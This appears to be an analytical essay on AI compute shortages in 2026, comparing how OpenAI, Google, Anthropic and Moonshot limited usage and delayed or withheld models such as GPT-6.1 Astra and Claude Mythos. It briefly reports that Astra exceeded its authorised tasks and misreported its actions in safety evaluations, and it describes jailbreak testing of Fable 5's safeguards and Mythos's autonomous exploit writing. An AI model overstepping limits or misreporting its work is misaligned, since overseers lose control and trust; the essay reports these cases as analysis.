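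A staggered launch alone is therefore weak evidence of a shortage. Astra is also strong evidence against the idea that shortages keep dangerous models from being released. By Brockman's account, OpenAI had too little compute for its own top priorities that year, yet it was able to offer a model with critical hacking ability to every Plus subscriber. The safeguards determined what those subscribers could use it for.

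OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the release in late September. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help in both ChatGPT and Codex (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

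More chips would not have brought GPT-6.1 Astra out any earlier, and no subscription included it at any price. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was not much longer than the 2023 pause in sign-ups. New subscribers in 2023 eventually got the product they had been waiting for, but the cancelled model, which had failed the tests, remained unreleased and customers got its successor instead.

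But such a decision depends on the company's own judgement. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

### Google's missing flagship

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was also late in 2026, and some accounts connect the delay with the shortage of compute. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the model would arrive in June. Late that month, Sina's *为解决Token消耗短板，谷歌 Gemini 3.5 Pro 推迟至 7 月升级上线* (2026) reported a delay until July so that Google could reduce the number of tokens the model used. Of all the reports, this one comes closest to describing a shortage of serving compute. But heavy token use also makes a model slower and more expensive for customers, so Google had good reason to reduce it even without a shortage.

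By mid-July, Google was months behind schedule because it was still trying to improve the model's abilities, particularly in programming, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Reuters. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* reports that Google updated the training data in late June to improve Gemini's coding, with disappointing results. iFeng's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) says Bloomberg's sources also mentioned the many groups inside Google that have a say in a release and the work of fitting a model into products such as Search and Maps, but they did not mention chips.

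MarketScale's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro slips behind schedule amid benchmark misses* lists poor coding results, a complicated release process and the departure of researchers as specific causes of the delay, though it also calls the delay a symptom of a wider infrastructure problem. Its evidence of scarcity at Google is the cap on Meta's use of Gemini, which applied to models already on sale.

A compute shortage might still have contributed indirectly to the delay. According to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), changing a large Pro model takes more compute than changing the smaller Flash models, so several research teams can try different ideas on Flash at once. Google said during the same period that its supply of compute was still tight. With more chips, its researchers could perhaps have tested more versions of Pro and found a good one sooner. But Google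 reportedly discarded the candidates it had because they improved too little on Flash, so the immediate obstacle was quality. The evidence that compute caused the delay is thin, and it concerns chips for research rather than for serving customers.

Whatever delayed Google's flagship Pro model also didn't stop the company from releasing other capable models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, passed about 74 percent of runs on a test of whether coding agents can carry out short requests in existing software, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Shao reports that Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task, about a fifth of Opus's $11.84.

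Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out. Instead, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It planned to widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The general release followed on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). That was 105 days after the end of June, the latest date that would have met Pichai's promise. For the last 13 of those days, Google gave testing as its reason for limiting access.

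## Anthropic in 2026: usage limits and the deals that lifted them

Anthropic's compute shortage in early 2026 is easier to follow than OpenAI's because Anthropic announced when it tightened and loosened its usage limits. It also had to tell investors what it paid for compute when it prepared to go public later that year.

### From a short outage to tighter limits

On 21 January 2026, some users of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 got errors or slow answers for about an hour and a half. The outage affected Claude's website, its coding agent Claude Code, and the API, through which software developers pay for Claude by the token. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) attributes the outage to "insufficient compute capacity allocated to meet demand". Engineers ended it by giving the model more chips, so Anthropic evidently had chips available that it hadn't assigned to Sonnet.

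By March, Anthropic could no longer solve its compute shortage by temporarily reallocating chips. On 26 March, Thariq Shihipar, an employee, announced that the five-hour usage allowances on the Free, Pro and Max plans would run down faster during peak weekday hours. He expected about 7 percent of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that subscribers to the $20 Pro plan were the most affected, while only about 2 percent of people on the largest Max plan would notice much difference.

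Weekly allowances stayed the same, so subscribers could still use Claude as much by working at other times. Shihipar advised people to move their heaviest background jobs out of the peak, according to Claw Times. Anthropic's promotion that month, which doubled allowances outside busy hours, used the same six-hour window. The peak takes up 30 of the 168 hours in a week, or about 18 percent. Anthropic seems to have had too few chips for those hours but enough for the rest of the week.

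Anthropic blocked OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and similar tools only on flat-rate plans, where subscribers pay the same even if an agent runs day and night. People could still connect these tools to Claude by paying per token, so the block raised the price of such use without forbidding it.

Then some Pro subscribers found that Claude Code had disappeared from their plan. Anthropic called this a limited test on a small share of users, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*.

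### The dispute over quality

A company can also save compute by having its model do less work on each request. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting from high to medium. The setting controls how long Claude thinks before it answers, and thinking uses tokens, so the change reduced the compute needed for a typical task.

Many developers complained that Claude had become careless. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that between late February and early March, Claude began to read fewer files before editing code, made more mistakes and needed more correction. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had hidden part of Claude's reasoning without reducing it.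 He said Anthropic had lowered the default in response to users who thought Claude used too many tokens.

Anthropic's engineers gave a different reason in April. They wrote that at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. They traced the complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and related products, and wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the API nor the models' trained parameters were affected. Another of the changes, on 26 March, cleared some of Claude's older thinking, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, according to gu-log (2026). The company had dealt with all three by 20 April, and it then reset every subscriber's usage limits.

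The users were right that the product had got worse, because Anthropic had chosen to make Claude think less at the default setting. Its denial is still accurate if it refers only to the model. Claude Code users could raise the effort again, but Nolan reports that Pro subscribers on the desktop version couldn't.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic lowered the default because it lacked chips. The best evidence against this is that it restored the high setting on 7 April, while its peak-hour limits were still in force and a month before it announced any relief. That would have been difficult if a chip shortage had forced the cut. However, overloaded chips can also slow answers, so the shortage may have contributed to the delays that Anthropic's engineers were trying to fix.

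### Planning for low growth

AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will want it. Amodei, who would rather lose some customers than buy too much, said there was "no hedge on earth" against overbuying, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. In December 2025 he said Anthropic planned around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

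A standard result in operations research, the newsvendor problem, shows how cautious this is. A newspaper seller has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The order that maximises expected profit covers demand up to this percentile:

best percentile = cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of an unused unit)

Buying only enough for the 10th-percentile forecast is the best choice if an unused unit costs nine times as much as a missing one. That ratio may be reasonable for a young company, since a shortage loses some customers and too many unpaid bills could end the business. But a company that buys so little should expect to run short in nine cases out of ten. Anthropic probably wasn't quite so cautious. Amodei may have meant that it could still pay its bills in the low case, which would leave room to buy somewhat more than that case required.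 Even so, the plan was likely to cause a shortage.

Demand then grew much faster than Anthropic had planned for. Amodei said on 6 May that the company had prepared for tenfold growth and seen something more like 80-fold, according to Gergely's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* He didn't specify the period, but Nolan reports that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April. At that pace, revenue would grow almost 90-fold in a year, so Amodei was probably giving an annual rate.

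In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, but its compute costs were only four times as high, according to Parekh (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. Some of the difference must come from more efficient models and from changes in what customers bought, but the company was also spreading its chips over many more customers.

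### A rival's spare chips

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. On the same day it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise customers. It also stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and let API customers use its large Opus models much more heavily.

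This timing is strong evidence that compute was the binding constraint. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic raised the limits immediately but expected to get the chips "within the month". It may have already received the first ones, or it may have released a reserve once it knew more were coming. It also credited other recent deals for the increase.

| Restriction | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
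| Too few chips for Sonnet 4.5 | 21 January | 21 January | About 86 minutes |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Faster-draining allowances at peak hours | 26 March | 6 May | 41 days |

The visible shortage therefore lasted 15 weeks, from the January outage to the SpaceX deal, or less than six weeks counting only the peak-hour limits. The announcement did not mention free users or OpenClaw, so the restrictions on them may have lasted longer.

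If Anthropic's capacity had grown only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, it would have taken about seven months to double. Anthropic got relief sooner because the chips already existed. SpaceX had merged with xAI, which develops the rival model Grok, and Colossus 1 made up around 45 percent of their combined capacity. Gergely suspects that much of it was idle because few businesses used Grok. If that is right, the deal increased the total use of AI without adding any chips; otherwise, it moved chips from one frontier developer to another.

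Anthropic had arranged much larger supplies elsewhere, but they would take longer to arrive, whereas Colossus 1 was already built and had its own power supply. Amazon had agreed to provide up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom would begin to arrive in 2027. Some of Colossus 1's chips were ageing H100s. According to Axios, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was reserving the best.

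Anthropic kept renting more computing capacity from SpaceX. By June it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at two sites, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is about $5.30 per chip per hour. By October it had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December.

### Subscribers and customers who pay by the token

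The March limits applied to people on monthly plans, while businesses that paid by the token kept their access. Those businesses brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). They also paid for any extra usage, whereas extra usage by subscribers only added to Anthropic's costs. A company in this position will normally limit its subscribers first.

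The January outage also affected API customers, and Anthropic limits how fast they can use its models. It raised those limits substantially in May, so some of the heaviest users had probably wanted more than they could get. But a customer with moderate needs and a credit card could use Claude throughout the shortage.

Subscribers could also get around the limits by waiting a few hours for a new allowance, working in the evening or paying by the token. Somebody who wanted Claude's help with a cyberattack would have faced an inconvenient delay or a larger bill.

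Anthropic has published one figure about misuse. It estimated that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Violations aren't necessarily dangerous, and the estimate isn't broken down by month or type. But violators bought a lot of compute in a year when ordinary subscribers were hitting usage limits.

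### Where frustrated users went

OpenAI tried to win over people whose usage Anthropic had limited. When Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits, OpenAI said it would double its own usage allowances, and its revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo. Nobody has published how many users switched. Nolan reports that many people had also left ChatGPT for Claude after the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of AI.

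Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, even though the peak-hour limits were in force for the first five weeks of the second quarter. The users who left must have been few compared with those who joined, or mostly subscribers who brought in little money.

Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, after Anthropic had obtained far more chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to unpopular Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concern about how long Anthropic kept customers' data. He doesn't list usage limits as a cause.

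A developer who gave up on Claude Code could use OpenAI's Codex, which does much the same work. That switch hardly changes how much people use capable coding agents, so it gives little reason to think the shortage lowered the total risk. People who waited or switched to a weaker model did reduce the risk a little for a few weeks.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that its ability to train and offer its best models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It added that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both suppliers and competitors, and might put their own needs first. Anthropic's experience in the spring makes this risk credible,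 even though the company has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of.

By then the company had committed to spending roughly $800 billion. Other totals range from $542 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because the first version of the filing left the totals in its table blank, so readers had to add up the deals themselves, and some left out the leases for chips and data centres. The highest figure comes from a 10 November amendment and covers payments as late as 2045. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of the largest cloud agreements.

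| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft; it can also cancel undelivered capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

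Anthropic must pay the first three minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, which could reverse the effect of the spring shortage. In March the company had a reason to discourage use at busy times, but once it has paid for chips, leaving them idle wastes money. If demand is lower than expected, it will want to use the spare chips by cutting prices or raising limits, and deployment could then grow faster than it would have without such contracts.

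The headline total is a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic will have soon, because only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $39 billion at an annual rate, so the commitments imply that spending will rise about 1.8-fold. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than it has ordered.

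Anthropic has also become more willing to pay for compute at short notice. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its long-term deals. As a result, compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on this compute and on $2.0 billion of accounting charges for matching donations. Shareholders were therefore paying to avoid another shortage like the one in the spring, much of which Anthropic had passed on to its customers.

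That protection could end. Musk has said that the short notice period was SpaceX's idea, and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the chips because frontier compute was scarce. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as the contracts allow, Anthropic would lose the capacity between early April and the end of May 2027. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with chips in data centres built for it, but some of its future supply depends on partners' financing, buildings or permits. It puts the commitments that depend on such conditions, or that one side can still cancel, at $213.8 billion, and expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027.

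## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld for danger or for lack of compute

On 7 April 2026, while its subscribers still faced the tighter peak-hour limits, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far. It gave access to only about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. The members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*.

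Anthropic said it withheld Mythos because the model was too good at hacking. But the company was also short of chips, and Mythos was expensive to run. Either reason could have kept the model from the public, but more chips would solve only the shortage.

### The hacking ability

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos "largely due to" the model's skill in cybersecurity, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). In the tests described there, the model found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. It also worked out how to exploit them, without human help. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Another was a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that 5 million automated tests had missed, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts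 rattled* reports.

Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models. On 5 May, Amodei said that a previous model had found about 20 vulnerabilities in Firefox three months before, and that Mythos had found almost 300 (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

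Mythos stood out because it could often write an attack for a flaw as well as find it. A working attack proves that the flaw is real and saves an attacker the hardest part of the work. A long list of flaws doesn't prove unusual danger by itself, because almost any new bug-finding tool finds flaws that older tools missed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary". He thought defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs.

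The safety explanation has some gaps, though. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos. The company was free to weigh cost and competition along with danger, so outsiders had no written standard to check the decision against. The word "largely" also allows for other reasons, which Anthropic didn't name.

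Neither the danger nor the shortage of chips stopped Anthropic from deploying Mythos internally. Its staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before allowing widespread internal use, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems.

### Expensive tokens

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written. That is five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model two months later. A draft announcement that leaked in March reportedly called Mythos very expensive to serve. But the price is only a rough guide to what the model costs to run. Anthropic gave Glasswing's members and some other participants up to $100 million in credits, so many of them weren't spending their own money, and the company may have set a high price mainly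 to discourage waste.

Ben Thompson, who writes about the business of technology, makes the economic argument in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. A company that has paid for its chips will always keep them busy, so chips that serve one customer can't serve another. Thompson's example is Microsoft, which used many of its newest chips for its own products and research. Its finance chief told investors that its cloud business would have grown faster if it had received all of them. Anthropic was already too short of compute to serve its existing models well. Offering Mythos widely, especially to subscribers who pay a flat fee, would have made the shortage worse.

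Thompson also suggested a commercial motive less related to chips. Competitors can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of doing this with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By limiting Mythos to known customers, Anthropic could protect its lead and keep its prices up. Thompson still supported using Mythos to fix software before a wider release, because he expected some later model to be a serious threat even if this one wasn't.

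There is also an argument about hardware. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Mythos, but suppose that it has 10 trillion parameters, ten times as many as Kimi K2.6, and stores each in one byte. They would fill 10 terabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second on paper, but only about 30 percent of that in practice, going by Emberson and Sevilla's comparison with real test runs. The speed for each user would then be at most:

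(0.3 × 576 terabytes per second) / 10 terabytes = about 17 tokens per second

That is half the 35 tokens a second that Emberson and Sevilla took as the slowest acceptable speed. Speculative decoding could make up the difference, but the smaller servers that many clouds still use would do worse than a full rack. Google's TPUv7 chips work together in much larger groups and would suit such a model better. Anthropic expected about a gigawatt of them during 2026, and perhaps not many before the second half of the year. By one rough estimate, serving Mythos without them would have cost at least twice as much. If that is right, Anthropic would have had a good reason to wait even if the model had been harmless.

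This argument depends heavily on a guess about the model's size. Glasswing's members could also use Mythos through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, which don't run on Google's chips, so other hardware could evidently serve the model, at least to a few dozen customers.

### Fifty customers or everybody

Amodei has said that Mythos used only a very small fraction of Anthropic's compute. This is easy to believe, but he was describing a programme with about 50 members, and a general release would have been far larger.

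The credits give an idea of the programme's scale. At Mythos's prices, a request with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 tokens of answer costs 20 cents for the prompt and 12.5 cents for the answer. The full $100 million would pay for about 308 million such requests, or 2.8 trillion tokens. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month that spring, a rate at which they would have used up the entire preview's credits in less than a day and a half.

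For a general release, suppose that each Mythos token takes five times as much compute as an Opus token, as the prices suggest, and that customers move a fifth of their work from Opus to Mythos. Total use stays the same, but the compute required becomes:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times as much

If Anthropic's computing capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, it would take almost six months to catch up. If customers moved only a twentieth of their work to Mythos, Anthropic would need 1.2 times as much compute, which would take a little under two months to add. So a shortage could plausibly have delayed a general release by months, even though the preview used very little compute.

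But Anthropic could have sold Mythos by the token to anyone willing to pay, and let the high price limit demand. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers this way when it was short of chips. If Mythos used no more than five times as much compute as Opus, Anthropic would have earned at least as much per chip from selling Mythos as from selling Opus. Thompson's reasoning would then favour selling Mythos to the highest bidders rather than withholding it. A lack of chips explains why Anthropic kept Mythos out of flat-rate subscriptions much better than why a bank or a software company couldn't buy access at full price.

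Amodei has also said that releasing Mythos would have helped the business and that Anthropic delayed it because of the risk of cyberattacks. He has an interest in presenting the decision as a sacrifice, but calculations from token prices support his account, unless Mythos cost much more to serve than its price suggests.

### The White House steps in

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. The White House objected. Officials had security concerns and also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve the new organisations without hindering the government's own use of the model, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

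The security concerns had some basis. The Next Web reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

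Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply: "Compute is not a constraint." This was probably true for 120 organisations. If the first 50 used a very small fraction of Anthropic's chips, 120 similar ones would use 2.4 times that fraction, which is still small. The officials may have been thinking of the shortage Anthropic's ordinary customers faced at the time, but Anthropic could have given Glasswing priority over those customers.

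On 2 June, about five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations, twice as many as it had proposed in April. This followed several weeks of work with the government and others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which may have eased the worry about compute. The officials may equally have been satisfied with the security arrangements, since each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's requirements before getting access.

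To the extent that fear of a shortage caused this delay, it slowed defenders, including the suppliers of power, water and healthcare admitted in June. Glasswing's first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks. At the same average rate, 70 more organisations would have found roughly 8,500 between the objection and the expansion. The loss to defenders was probably smaller, because Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking and fixing flaws, not finding them.

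### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. By then the company had both new safeguards and new chips from a deal made with SpaceX a month earlier, so the release date fits either explanation.

The release terms are more informative. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse, and Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

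Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this switch happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The classifiers also check for attempts at distillation, which is training another model on Fable 5's outputs. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would make the model behave as if it had no safeguards, but didn't find one. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

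The following table shows who could use each ability before and after the release.

| Ability | From 7 April | From 9 June | Main limit after 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| General work, paid by the token | Nobody outside the cybersecurity programme | Anyone | Price |
| General work, within a subscription | Nobody | Subscribers until 22 June, then only for an extra charge | Compute |
| Advanced hacking | Glasswing's members | Glasswing's members | Safety |

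The last row is the best evidence that Anthropic's concern about danger was real. A customer who moved from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would have needed no more chips for the same work and paid the same price. Anthropic still refused to give most customers Mythos 5, and a shortage of compute can't explain that difference in access between the two models.

The second row shows that compute mattered as well. Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It planned to remove the model from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity, but it set no such limit for customers who paid by the token. So when Anthropic was worried about compute but satisfied with the safeguards, it limited only subscribers. It could have done the same in April if compute had been the only problem.

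So the binding constraint was probably safeguards for any public release, and compute for including the model in subscriptions. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 now because it felt more confident in its guardrails (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

However, Anthropic's account of the safeguards changed quickly. On 2 June it wrote that it and all other developers had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it called its safeguards "robust enough". Testers had been working on them for weeks, so Anthropic must have started developing them before 2 June. The first statement may have meant safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, and blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless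 ones. Anthropic may have decided to accept the imprecision in order to release the model sooner. It also had a commercial reason to hurry, because it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before.

Fable 5 cost 60 percent less than Mythos Preview, but the difference is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't explain it. If Fable 5 was much cheaper to run, or ran on better chips, high serving costs may have contributed to the wait. If Mythos Preview's April price was mainly meant to stop partners from wasting tokens, we can learn little about compute from the reduction.

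The limit due to compute weakened within weeks once a competitor offered a good alternative, but the limit due to danger remained. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans, for up to half of their usage allowance. Simon Willison, a software developer, attributes the original plan to concerns about compute, and the change to competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*). He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free enough chips. By late 2026, even the $20 Pro plan included the newer Fable 5.2, at a token price of $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams still had to apply for the version with advanced hacking abilities.

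Whatever its cause, the nine-week wait gave software makers some time to prepare. In early May, though, Amodei said that Mythos had found tens of thousands of flaws and that only a small fraction had been fixed. He guessed that other leading AI companies were one to three months behind Anthropic, and Chinese developers perhaps six to 12. But Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already available and had done almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of complete cyberattacks. Withholding Mythos couldn't delay similar models from Anthropic's competitors.

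### Offline in an evening

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a US export control order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic didn't try to sort customers by nationality.

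The government didn't give Anthropic its detailed reasons. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) gives two accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally called officials about it. Sacks said Amodei had declined a White House request to fix Fable 5 or take it offline. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute had also announced on launch day that they could get harmful answers from the model, and after two more days of work could sometimes get it to carry out several harmful steps in a row.

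Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases by leading developers.

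The order restricted access far more effectively than any of Anthropic's shortages. Customers could get around the spring's usage limits, but after the order nobody could use Fable 5 at any price, although Anthropic had the chips to run it. The government could also choose who got access back first. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5, the version with more dangerous abilities, to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The public got the safer Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

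For two weeks, the order also kept Mythos 5 from the defenders Anthropic had built it for. It applied to only two models, so customers could still use Opus 4.8 or switch to GPT-5.5. If Anthropic was right that those models could find the same flaws, the order did little to stop that particular misuse, even though it took effect within hours.

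## Chinese developers under US chip controls

The order of 12 June took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off its own models. The US government has no such power over models made in China, but since October 2022 it has restricted which chips Chinese companies can buy, so their shortage is partly deliberate. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest controls, describes their aim as limiting the compute that companies based in China can get to develop and deploy frontier models. The controls have also influenced who runs Chinese models in the rest of the world and with what safeguards, although this was not part of that aim.

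### The rush for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own benchmarks generally place K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Two days after the launch, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions because demand had nearly reached its capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, as quoted in Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). It promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. According to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026), the pause applied only to consumer plans, and Moonshot gave all its available compute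 to existing subscribers. Software developers could still pay for K3 by the token.

A popular launch can exhaust a company's chips even without export controls. OpenAI, which faced none, paused sign-ups in November 2023, much as Moonshot did later. The controls matter more when a company then tries to find extra capacity. An American company can rent a rival's data centre, as Anthropic did, while a Chinese company has fewer options. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) also points to K3's aggressive pricing. If Moonshot had charged more, it might have had enough chips for everyone still willing to pay.

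The shortage also affected existing subscribers. Shen reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. According to DeepInfra, a company that hosts models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 32 tokens a second on Moonshot's own service in July and 47 in November. The July speed was slightly below the 35 tokens a second that Emberson and Sevilla treated as the minimum acceptable speed.

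### Running K3 on other companies' chips

People who couldn't subscribe soon had other ways to use K3. On 27 July, eight days after the pause began, Moonshot published the model's weights (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

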